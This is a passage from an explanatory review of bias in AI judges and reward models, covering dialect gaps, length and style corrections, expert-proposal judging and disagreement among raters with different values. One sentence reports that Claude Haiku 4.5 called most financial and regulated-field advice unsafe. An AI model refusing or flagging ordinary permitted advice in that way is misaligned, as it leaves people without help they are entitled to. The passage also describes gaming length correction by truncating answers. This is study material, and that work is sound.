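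A correction based on one set of texts could therefore do harm on the other. SOLAR-10.7B favoured mainstream English by 0.47 on the converted answers, so a developer correcting for that gap would raise the model's scores for African American English. But on the human-written texts, the model already favoured African American English by 0.65. The correction would widen that gap, which would be harmful if both versions deserve the same score.

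Neither set shows which direction is typical when people use a chatbot. The human-written texts had no questions attached, so the models scored them as replies to an empty prompt, and a tweet is unlike most chatbot answers. The converted answers have the right format, but the conversion may have damaged them.

### What the conversion may distort

Some of the converted text is hard to recognise as any variety of English. For example, "details" became "deatals", and "tearing anyone down" became "tearing anyone don". Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated social media posts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The reward models may have been reacting partly to garbled spelling. Testing them on mainstream English with a similar number of random misspellings would help to separate the effect of misspelling from that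 of dialect.

Yang (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Dialect Tax*, testing language models on reasoning problems from ReDial, a collection that speakers of African American English had rewritten by hand. Accuracy fell by 3.09 percentage points on the dialect versions, but by no more than 1.23 points when Yang added random typing errors or translated the problems into other languages. Garbling therefore probably doesn't explain the whole dialect effect, although reward models might behave differently.

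The conversion could also understate the effect. The classifier estimated the share of African American English at 6% in the original better answers, 10% in the converted ones and 39% in texts people wrote in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier research in which tests with artificial dialect text underestimated the effects of real dialect.

Mire and colleagues assumed that the original preferences still applied after the text was converted to African American English, but some speakers of the dialect might choose different answers. If so, part of the measured loss of accuracy isn't an error by the reward model.

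### Steering replies towards mainstream English

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer answers in African American English or mainstream English by keeping the question fixed and changing only the dialect of the answer. When the question was in African American English, all 17 models gave the mainstream answer a higher reward, with effect sizes (d) between 0.34 and 0.85. The effect sizes were similar when the question was in mainstream English, between 0.39 and 0.96.

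Training a language model on these rewards therefore favors replies in mainstream English, however the user writes. Garbled answers may again explain some of the preference.

Some speakers of African American English may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and others in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer would need to know which replies speakers prefer before treating the whole gap as an error.

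### Gaps that change direction between tasks

Yang also tested ten reward models from three developers on 1,200 ReDial problems of four types. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the problem in standard English and once after the same problem in African American English. A model that responded only to meaning would give the answer the same reward both times.

The table shows the average gap across the ten models for each type of problem. A positive gap means a higher reward after the standard English version. The last column shows each gap minus the plain average of the four gaps, 0.0625.

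| Type of problem | Original gap | Gap after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | +0.3675 |
| Maths | +0.04 | −0.0225 |
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.1425 |
| Planning | −0.14 | −0.2025 |
| Average | +0.0625 | 0 |

After the correction, the average gap is zero, but answers to algorithm problems in African American English still get lower rewards, and answers to planning problems get higher ones. The correction widened the gaps for logic and planning because they already favoured the dialect. It reduced the average squared gap by only about 7%.

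In the earlier examples, each group had a single error, which a separate correction could remove. Here, even a correction specific to African American English fails because errors within the group have opposite signs. Each combination of dialect and task would need its own correction. If the 25 labels from the 5% group in the earlier example were split across the four tasks, each task would have only about six.

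A model's overall average can also hide differences between tasks. Two of the ten models, Skywork's Llama 3B and Gemma 27B, showed no detectable mean gap, but Yang reports that every model's preferred dialect changes with the topic. That claim has less support than the pooled result, because the paper gives no figures for individual models on each task. The pooled gaps could change sign even if no single model's did, for example if one model strongly favoured standard English on algorithms and another strongly favoured African American English on planning.

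The average gap also changed with the underlying language model. Ai2, a research institute, built one reward model on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and another on the version trained to follow instructions. The first favoured standard English by 0.41 and the second favoured African American English by 0.19. Applying the first model's correction to the second would widen the second's gap.

All the task gaps are small, with d no higher than 0.25, and the gap for maths isn't statistically significant. The reward models use different scales, so those with widely spread rewards have more influence on the pooled figures. An average gap of 0.01 was clearly significant for one QRM model, but a gap of −0.03 was not significant for Skywork's Llama 3B.

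These gaps also compare different prompts, so they need not affect training, but they would distort comparisons between dialects and any shared pass mark.

In another test, Yang gave the reward models single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate". The two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the gap doesn't measure dialect bias alone. But the result shows that a model's preference for individual words may not predict how it treats whole passages.

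The word test also produced opposite results for different dialects. Skywork's Gemma 27B scored fragments found only in Indian English 2.15 points lower than their standard English counterparts, and those found only in Singaporean English 2.08 points higher. An equally weighted average of the two gaps would be close to zero.

Like dialect bias, a reward model's bias towards certain writing styles can depend on the prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. It concludes that a simple global correction can't remove this preference, because it varies with the prompt and is hard to separate from the content of the answer.

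### Other dialects and non-native writing

AI judges can appear consistent across dialects while disagreeing with people in all of them. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small models rate the toxicity of statements, most of them machine-made, in 60 language varieties. Each model's accuracy in a dialect was, on average, within about 2 to 8 percentage points of its accuracy in the standard variety. But the models agreed with human labels only about 49% of the time. Comparing accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge is too harsh in one dialect and too lenient in another.

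Differences between African American and standard English were larger in real tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had six language models label posts as positive, negative or neutral. To limit translation errors, it considered only posts that kept the same label after an AI model translated them into standard English and back. Still, 13% to 48% of these posts received a different label in standard English, depending on the model.

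A recent test found little bias against non-native English. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 AI conference papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers. Six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the two versions nearly identical average scores, and none significantly favoured either. The method could detect a preference, since three of the reviewers, when told to give substantial weight to style, scored the native version higher 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. However, the non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, unlike many of the learners' essays discussed earlier.

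The same reviewers penalised cautious wording. They scored the confident version of a paper above its hedged version 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the opposite for 2.8%. An evaluator who compared only native and non-native writing would find almost nothing to correct, but cautious writers would still receive lower scores.

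Human reference labels can carry a bias too. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with versions rewritten by native speakers. On a 5-point scale, 1,536 native raters scored the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for qualities such as intelligence, and 0.49 lower for qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness.

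All six AI judges also scored the learners lower, but by at most 0.38 on warmth and trustworthiness. Correcting the judges to match the human average for each group would widen that gap to 0.49. A lower fluency score may be fair, but rating people as less considerate because of how they write a second language is harder to justify. The judges also scored learners differently according to their first language, whereas the human raters showed no significant difference.

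### Attempts at repair

Researchers have tried to reduce dialect bias in language models by changing the models' training data or internal calculations. Neither of the following studies tested whether a reward model became more accurate.

Adding dialect text to the training data had little effect in one experiment. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on human preference data that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. They measured which personality traits the model associated with speakers of each dialect. Before training, the model linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Training shifted the associations slightly towards African American English overall, but the pattern remained. Machine translation may have limited what the model could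 learn about the dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports more success with activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it runs. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal state after the dialect version and after the standard version across 7,000 pairs of texts. They then added a multiple of that average to its internal state at four layers.

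Given the start of a post in African American English and a choice of two continuations, steered models chose the dialect continuation 50% to 66% of the time, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. Their choices after standard English changed by less than 3 points. In a blind comparison, three native speakers judged the steered model's own continuations a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time, against 9.8% for the original model's. Steering also made sentiment labels more consistent, but even the best models still gave different labels to the two versions of about 14% of posts.

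## Length corrections and uncommon kinds of task

The best-known mean-level correction of an AI judge is for length bias. In 2024, many developers compared chatbots on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo had also written. The model's score was its win rate, the average probability that the judge preferred its answer to the baseline.

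Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. The baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. They use logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability. With a fixed baseline, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to instruction x is

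σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ(x))

where σ is the function used in the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms are:

- θ, the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline.
- φ · tanh(ΔL / s), the effect of length. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one.
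- ψ · γ(x), the effect of the instruction. γ(x) measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty matters to the comparison.

After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the method sets ΔL to zero, which removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as its instructions changed. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the gain was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

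### When a task needs the extra length

Each model has its own φ, but that φ applies to every instruction. The regression therefore assumes that length affects the judge equally on all tasks, though it allows a model to be better at some tasks than others. It also uses no human labels. It estimates length's effect on the judge and removes all of it, including any part that longer answers deserve.

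Suppose nine tenths of the instructions are everyday questions, where extra length is padding. The other tenth are requests for laboratory protocols, where the longer answer includes steps that the shorter one leaves out. The two models are otherwise equally good, so θ and the instruction term are zero. When the evaluated model's answer is long enough for the length term to add 0.8, the judge prefers it with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69 on both kinds of task. People also prefer the longer protocol 69% of the time, but they don't care about the padding in answers to everyday questions.

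| Kind of task | Share | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | After length control | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | +0.19 | 0 |
| Protocols | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.519 | 0.69 | 0.50 | +0.171 | −0.019 |

Length control removes almost 90% of the overall error. It eliminates the error on everyday questions, but it also removes the evaluated model's lead on protocols, where the judge had been right.

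Fitting φ separately for each kind of task wouldn't help in this example, because the judge responds to length the same way on both and the regression would give the same φ twice. Only human labels for the protocols could show that people value the extra length.

A test of cheating gives some evidence that this can happen in practice. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that answers of normal length would have done well. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, which barely affected honest models and lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

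Length can also affect a judge because longer answers contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and "information mass", which does. In its experiments, length influenced judges through information mass. Whether that information is useful depends on what the user asked for.

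Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't rule out harm to uncommon tasks, because requests that few users make have very little effect on an overall ranking. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple English instructions and that their method assumes evaluators want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That assumption is reasonable for most everyday questions but less reasonable when a user asks for a protocol.

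### Later corrections and public leaderboards

Later methods correct for length more flexibly, but they don't always correct each task separately. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates a reward model's length bias from the average reward of answers with similar lengths, so the bias need not follow one fixed curve. The method raised the performance of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. But answers of similar length can come from very different tasks, and the method still averages their rewards together.

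Chatbot Arena's operators applied a similar idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and this changed the ranking of models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, in five levels from very negative to very positive.

Since these votes come from people, style control removes part of a human preference. Some users may like lists because they look impressive, while others need numbered steps to follow a repair guide. Style control applies the same effect to all users, so it discounts both preferences equally. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, acknowledges a related problem with sentiment, which may be correlated with answer quality.

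Arena planned to add the sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard. Refitting the regression on each category's votes would let the estimated effect of style differ between categories, but common and rare tasks within a category would still share one estimate.

### How judges' errors vary with the task

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources, suggests that the value of length changes with the material. The more verbose answer tended to be preferred in a source called Nectar but rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K. A correction that marks down long answers could therefore improve agreement with the labels in PPE Best-of-K and reduce it in Nectar. The sources were also labelled differently, so the type of task may not be the only reason.

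Cao and colleagues also had the judges compare each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They used reference labels to fit a new set of attribute weights for each source. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The comparison was with the unadjusted judges, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the weights differ between sources.

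Judges also agree more about some qualities than others. When two judges in the same experiment chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose safety experiment is described earlier, found an even larger contrast between types of task. For English answers about violence and other overt harms, their six judges' agreement on safety was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, agreement was −0.04. The pattern was similar in the other five languages.

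Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice. Its verdicts on overt harms were closer to theirs. Applying the same adjustment to both to make Haiku more lenient would bring it closer to the other judges on advice but could make it too lenient on violence. Without human labels, the experiment can't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right about the advice.

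Position bias also varies from question to question, as GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts showed earlier. Evaluators can cancel much of this bias without knowing how it varies, by showing every pair in both orders. They can't do the same for length, because swapping the lengths of two answers would change their content.

### The case for one shared effect

A shared effect uses all the data, which makes it stable and harder to game. Dubois and colleagues compared length control, which uses a shared effect, with a method that calculates separate win rates for pairs where the model's answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then averages the two. The averaging method had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.98 for length control. Truncating GPT-4's answers raised its win rate by 40.8 percentage points under the averaging method and by 8.5 under length control. If one group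 contains only a few pairs, a developer can change the average by manipulating those few.

Groups defined by task can have the same problem. A task that makes up 5% of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would have about 40. If the judge's verdicts were simple wins and losses, about evenly split, the standard error of φ would be roughly 0.1 with all 805 instructions and 0.5 with 40. An evaluator could easily estimate a true effect of 1 as 0.5 or 1.5. Shrinking the task's estimate towards the shared one would reduce this noise, but on an unusual task it would also keep some of the error that comes from using the shared effect.

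Human labels, which are needed to tell useful length from padding, are even scarcer. With 32 labels per source, Cao and colleagues' new weights lowered the accuracy of two of the four judges tested. With 128, all four improved, by 1.08 to 2.93 percentage points. In a separate test on three sources, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. A correction for length alone might need fewer labels, since these judges had 87 weights to fit. But if a task makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would need 12,800 labels to include 128 from that task.

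Common kinds of task can have enough labels to estimate their own length correction. For the rarest kinds, a length effect estimated across all tasks may be the best estimate available, even if it is wrong for them.

### Choosing between safety research proposals

On some expert tasks, the AI judge has trouble telling good work from bad, and correcting its average bias can't fix that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

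Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so almost all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

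Baig and colleagues had already corrected for position bias by averaging each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, because swapping the order changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Across the two orders, the first and second proposals are each correct half the time, and the averaged model favours neither position, so its mean error is zero. Subtracting that mean therefore changes nothing, although most models still scored near chance.

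In another version of the task, models scored one proposal at a time. A model might then be too generous on average, but subtracting the same amount from both scores wouldn't change which proposal ranked higher, so Fable 5's accuracy in this version would stay at 58%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't solve the problem either. If a judge correctly identifies 60% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones, the correction multiplies random error in the judge's approval rate by five. Even a perfect estimate would give only the share of proposals that are good, while a research team choosing what to fund needs to know which ones are good.

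This resembles what Zhou and colleagues call judgment error, rather than bias, in their work on robust judges. A regression can remove the effect of a measured feature such as length, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks.

Some of the failure has an identifiable cause. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points on average. Subtracting an average error could not have done this, because it doesn't change how models compare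 the proposals.

Collecting enough expert labels to train or correct a judge would take a lot of expert time. The scoring and discussion sessions for TASTE took the researchers about 90 hours of work in total and produced 92 usable pairs. That is fewer than the 128 labels per source at which all four of Cao and colleagues' judges improved.

More labels also wouldn't remove every disagreement between experts. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted or combined importance, practicality and novelty differently.

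## Raters who hold different values

Two researchers can read a pair of proposals correctly and still choose different winners, because one cares more about novelty and the other about practicality. Neither has made a mistake to correct. The same is true of many questions people ask chatbots about religion, politics or grief. An AI judge can match the raters' average exactly and still choose an answer that some of them don't want.

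### A calibrated judge and a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and all of them would make the same choice again. A perfectly calibrated judge gives A a probability of 0.7. Its average bias is zero, so correcting that bias changes nothing. But a developer who needs one answer will always pick A because it is more probable, and the 30% will never get the answer they prefer.

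Correcting a worse judge gives the same result. If the judge reported 0.8, subtracting its error of 0.1 would give 0.7, and the choice would still be A.

The judge's zero error is the average of two large errors. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. The first group's average is 1, so the judge's 0.7 is 0.3 too low for them. It is 0.7 too high for the second group, whose average is 0. Weighted by the groups' sizes, the errors cancel: 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Someone who has only the pooled figure can't see either error without knowing which raters chose which answer.

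The developer could instead choose at random, giving A 70% of the time and B 30%. The minority would then get its answer 30% of the time, but the share of all raters who get what they want would fall from 70% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Giving each person the answer they prefer would satisfy everyone, but the developer would have to know those preferences.

It also matters whether the same people are in the minority every time. If a different 30% is in the minority on each of 100 questions, everyone gets their preferred answer about 70 times. If it is always the same 30%, they never get their preferred answer and everyone else always does. The average is 70 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data that track individual raters across questions.

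### Datasets that record who the raters are

Several research groups have collected ratings along with details about the raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a chatbot's replies were safe (*DICES Dataset*). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024; *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025; *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) asked people which replies they preferred. The latter paper includes both a survey and a separate dataset called Community Alignment.

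| Dataset | People | What they judged | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 in the US | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 123 |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 60–70 |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Replies from up to four models | 1 |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Four replies, most chosen to reflect different values | About 5,000 |
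| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the same five countries | Four replies | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The DICES conversations came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, but many are mild. In one that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, a person says they are fine, and the chatbot tells them they don't have to talk to it. Raters of DICES-350 answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe" and 33% "unsafe".

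A safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. A judge trained to match the majority would therefore miss many problems that the experts saw.

In PRISM, people talked to 21 models about subjects of their choice, many of them controversial, and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The ranking of the models depended on who was scoring. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people were noisy. Different choices of subject don't explain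 all of the disagreement, because people who typed nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still rated the replies differently.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated choosing one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, picked the model that those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited others. When all 100 were white, the chosen model seemed to suit the whole sample at least as well as when the 100 came from the full population. But it suited non-white participants less well, which the average for the whole sample did not show.

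The 70/30 example may also make the majority look larger than it usually is. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of getting the top score when a participant compared it with other models.

Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within countries. Their survey used 60 everyday prompts, and most of the replies differed along two scales researchers use to compare values across the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly in each of the four corners formed by the two scales.

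The 21 language models were much more alike than the people were. When the models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the human scores were in that region.

This uniformity can exclude a minority's preferred reply before raters make a choice. Someone who tells a chatbot about a loss may want a reply that refers to their faith, but they can't choose one if every reply on offer is secular. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. The diverse sets also made it easier to teach a model to favour a particular value. Fine-tuned models beat the original model on that value about half the time when trained on ordinary sets, and 70% to 90% of the time when trained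 on diverse sets.

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and others published in 2023, contains answers to opinion surveys from many countries. Researchers can use it to compare a model's answers with those of people in each country, but it doesn't record which chatbot replies people prefer.

### Whose opinions reward models fit

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used similar survey data to measure how well seven open reward models matched the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The dataset, OpinionQA, consists of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. Each model scored every answer to a question, and Yang converted those scores into shares that add up to 1.

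Yang then compared the model's shares with the shares of the group that chose each answer, using the Wasserstein distance, W. This measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to match the other. For a question with N answers,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and a model's alignment with a group is the average over all questions. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible one. For example, suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers from "very good" to "very bad", and the reward model's shares are in the reverse order. The distance is 1 step out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 0.67.

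The models fitted certain religious groups and people whose political views were further from the centre worst. They fitted people with incomes below $30,000 better, and Southerners with less formal education best. The models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

A reward model that gave all four answers the same score could produce part of this pattern. Its alignment would be 0.83 with the group in the example, higher than in the original example, but 0.50 with a group whose members all chose "very good". People with strong political views may give more one-sided answers, which would lower their alignment even with a model that wasn't biased towards other groups. The alignment measure can't distinguish this effect from bias towards other groups' opinions.

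### Telling a judge whose view to take

Yang also tried to improve the fit by telling the reward models whose opinion to represent. One prompt gave a short self-description, such as the person's age or religion. Another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third presented the same information as a survey question and answer. The effects were small, between 0.064 and 0.148 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and most models fitted the groups better without any of these prompts.

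A likely reason is that reward models learn from comparisons that rarely include information about the rater, so they have had little opportunity to learn that a description of a person should change which answer scores higher.

The prompts can also increase stereotyping. In a separate test, they made two of five reward models more likely to favour a stereotyped sentence over one that contradicted the stereotype, and made one model less likely to do so.

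General language models can follow such instructions better than the models Yang ran in 2024. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge which of two replies better reflected stated values, such as traditional or secular ones. On model-generated replies that the researchers curated and labelled by hand, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. On 120 comparisons from PRISM, it was right 85.8% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78.3% for security and self-expression.

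Recognising a stated value is easier than predicting what a group wants. A judge can reliably pick the more religious reply without being able to predict how many Brazilians would prefer it, or which ones. Developers who name the value have to answer that question themselves, instead of naming the group and leaving the judge to guess.

### Validation tests that favour the larger group

Before replacing human raters with an AI judge, a developer may test whether the judge agrees with people closely enough. Such a test can favour a judge that follows the majority. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed one with four steps:

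1. Draw three human labels at random for each item.
2. Replace one of the three with the AI judge's label.
3. Compare agreement beyond chance within the mixed panels and within the all-human panels.
4. Repeat on resampled items. The judge passes if at least 95% of the repetitions show that the replacement increased disagreement by less than 10%.

They then simulated ten raters in two groups, with each group having its own correct answer to every item. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more random errors than the human raters. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the other group was much larger, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters.

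The composition of the panels explains the result. When nine of the ten raters belong to one group, the two people who remain on a panel both come from that group 80% of the time, and a judge that represents the smaller group perfectly will keep disagreeing with them. The difference in pass rates disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

Omar and colleagues consider this the right behaviour when the aim is to preserve what raters have in common. They recommend two other versions of the test when the aim is to represent different perspectives. If the data record raters' groups, a developer can run the test separately within each one. If they don't, the developer can also fail any judge that makes the panels agree too much, since such a judge may be hiding real differences. The second version needs far more data. It passed a simulated judge exactly as accurate as the human raters only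 36% of the time with 200 items, and 52% of the time with 300.

On DICES-350, four of the AI judges tested passed when the panels came from all the raters: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its smaller open model Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latino raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups.

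These were narrow failures, and a judge that takes 13 tests has more chances to fail one by accident. But all three failed in the same group, which makes accident a less convincing explanation, although the judges may share errors. The passes are also weak evidence, because Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and agreement was lower in eight of the 13 groups.

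### Disagreement within groups

Demographic groups don't explain most of the disagreement about safety in DICES-350. Agreement was 0.20 among all the raters, and within the groups it ranged from 0.14 among white raters to 0.25 among Latino raters. If the groups explained most of the disagreement, raters would agree much more with members of their own group than with everyone else.

The ranking of the groups also depends on how researchers measure agreement. Aroyo and colleagues found that white raters chose the same answer most often but had the lowest agreement beyond chance. This can happen if a group gives most conversations the same label, because its raters would then often match by chance.

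Treating groups separately helps less when members of the same group disagree. Suppose two groups of equal size make up the 70/30 split, with 80% of the first and 60% of the second preferring A. A developer who followed each group's majority would still give A to everyone. The 30% who prefer B, two-thirds of whom are in the second group, would be no better off.

Demographic categories are also crude. Aroyo and colleagues use them as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, and they chose only a few categories to keep recruitment and analysis manageable. In DICES, "Asian" covers as many different backgrounds as it did in the essay studies.

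A developer could avoid categories by learning each person's preferences directly, but this takes a lot of data per person. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. If someone chooses the more traditional reply about half the time, an estimate of that share would have a standard error of about 0.11 with 19 relevant comparisons and about 0.06 with 67. That is enough to identify people with strong preferences, but not to tell apart those near the middle.

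### Mistakes and differences in priorities

The same 70/30 split can also arise when everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 30% of the time. Giving everyone A would then be the right decision. The pooled figure is 0.7 in both cases, so even a perfectly calibrated judge can't distinguish them.

Asking the same people again can show whether their disagreement comes from random mistakes or different values. Suppose 70% of raters choose A and 30% choose B. If the choices of B were random mistakes, 70% of the people who made them would choose A the second time. If they reflected values, nearly all of those people would choose B again. A dataset with one rating per item can't provide this check, however many raters it has.

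Some of the disagreement in DICES came from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters of DICES-350, including people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from error among the remaining raters needs more work. Removing unusual raters also risks excluding people with rare but sincere views, who may look inattentive.

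In a small experiment, Cao and colleagues found that people may see the same qualities in two answers but weigh them differently. Seven people compared pairs of answers in 21 cases, chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. Any two people agreed on which answer was better only 57.6% of the time on average, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on which answer had more of a particular quality, such as detail.

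AI judges showed a similar pattern in the larger part of the experiment, and their differences were too consistent to be random mistakes. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. Two halves of the data gave nearly the same weights for the same judge, with a reliability of at least 0.911, while the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609.

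Some disagreements, however, are about facts rather than taste. As noted earlier, AI judges that chose different winners often disagreed about factual accuracy too. In such cases, one of the two judges must usually be wrong, and treating the mistaken verdict as a minority view would preserve the error.

### When one standard is the aim

Developers often want a single standard. Omar and colleagues point out that training or scoring a model usually requires one target for each item. People also seem to want a common standard for some qualities. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. Their average rating for having a model reflect their own values was 54, with answers spread widely above and below it.

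Preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of users who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Other preferences conflict with the interests of people outside the conversation. In these cases a developer may have good reason to overrule a minority or a majority.

A developer can apply one standard to every user without adopting the majority's. A majority vote labels a reply safe even if 30% of raters consider it unsafe. The developer could instead treat a reply as unsafe once 30% of raters object, or once half the members of any one group do. Either rule would apply equally to every user. It would catch more of the replies that worry only some people, but also block more replies that most people consider harmless.

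## Calibrating a judge for many groups at once

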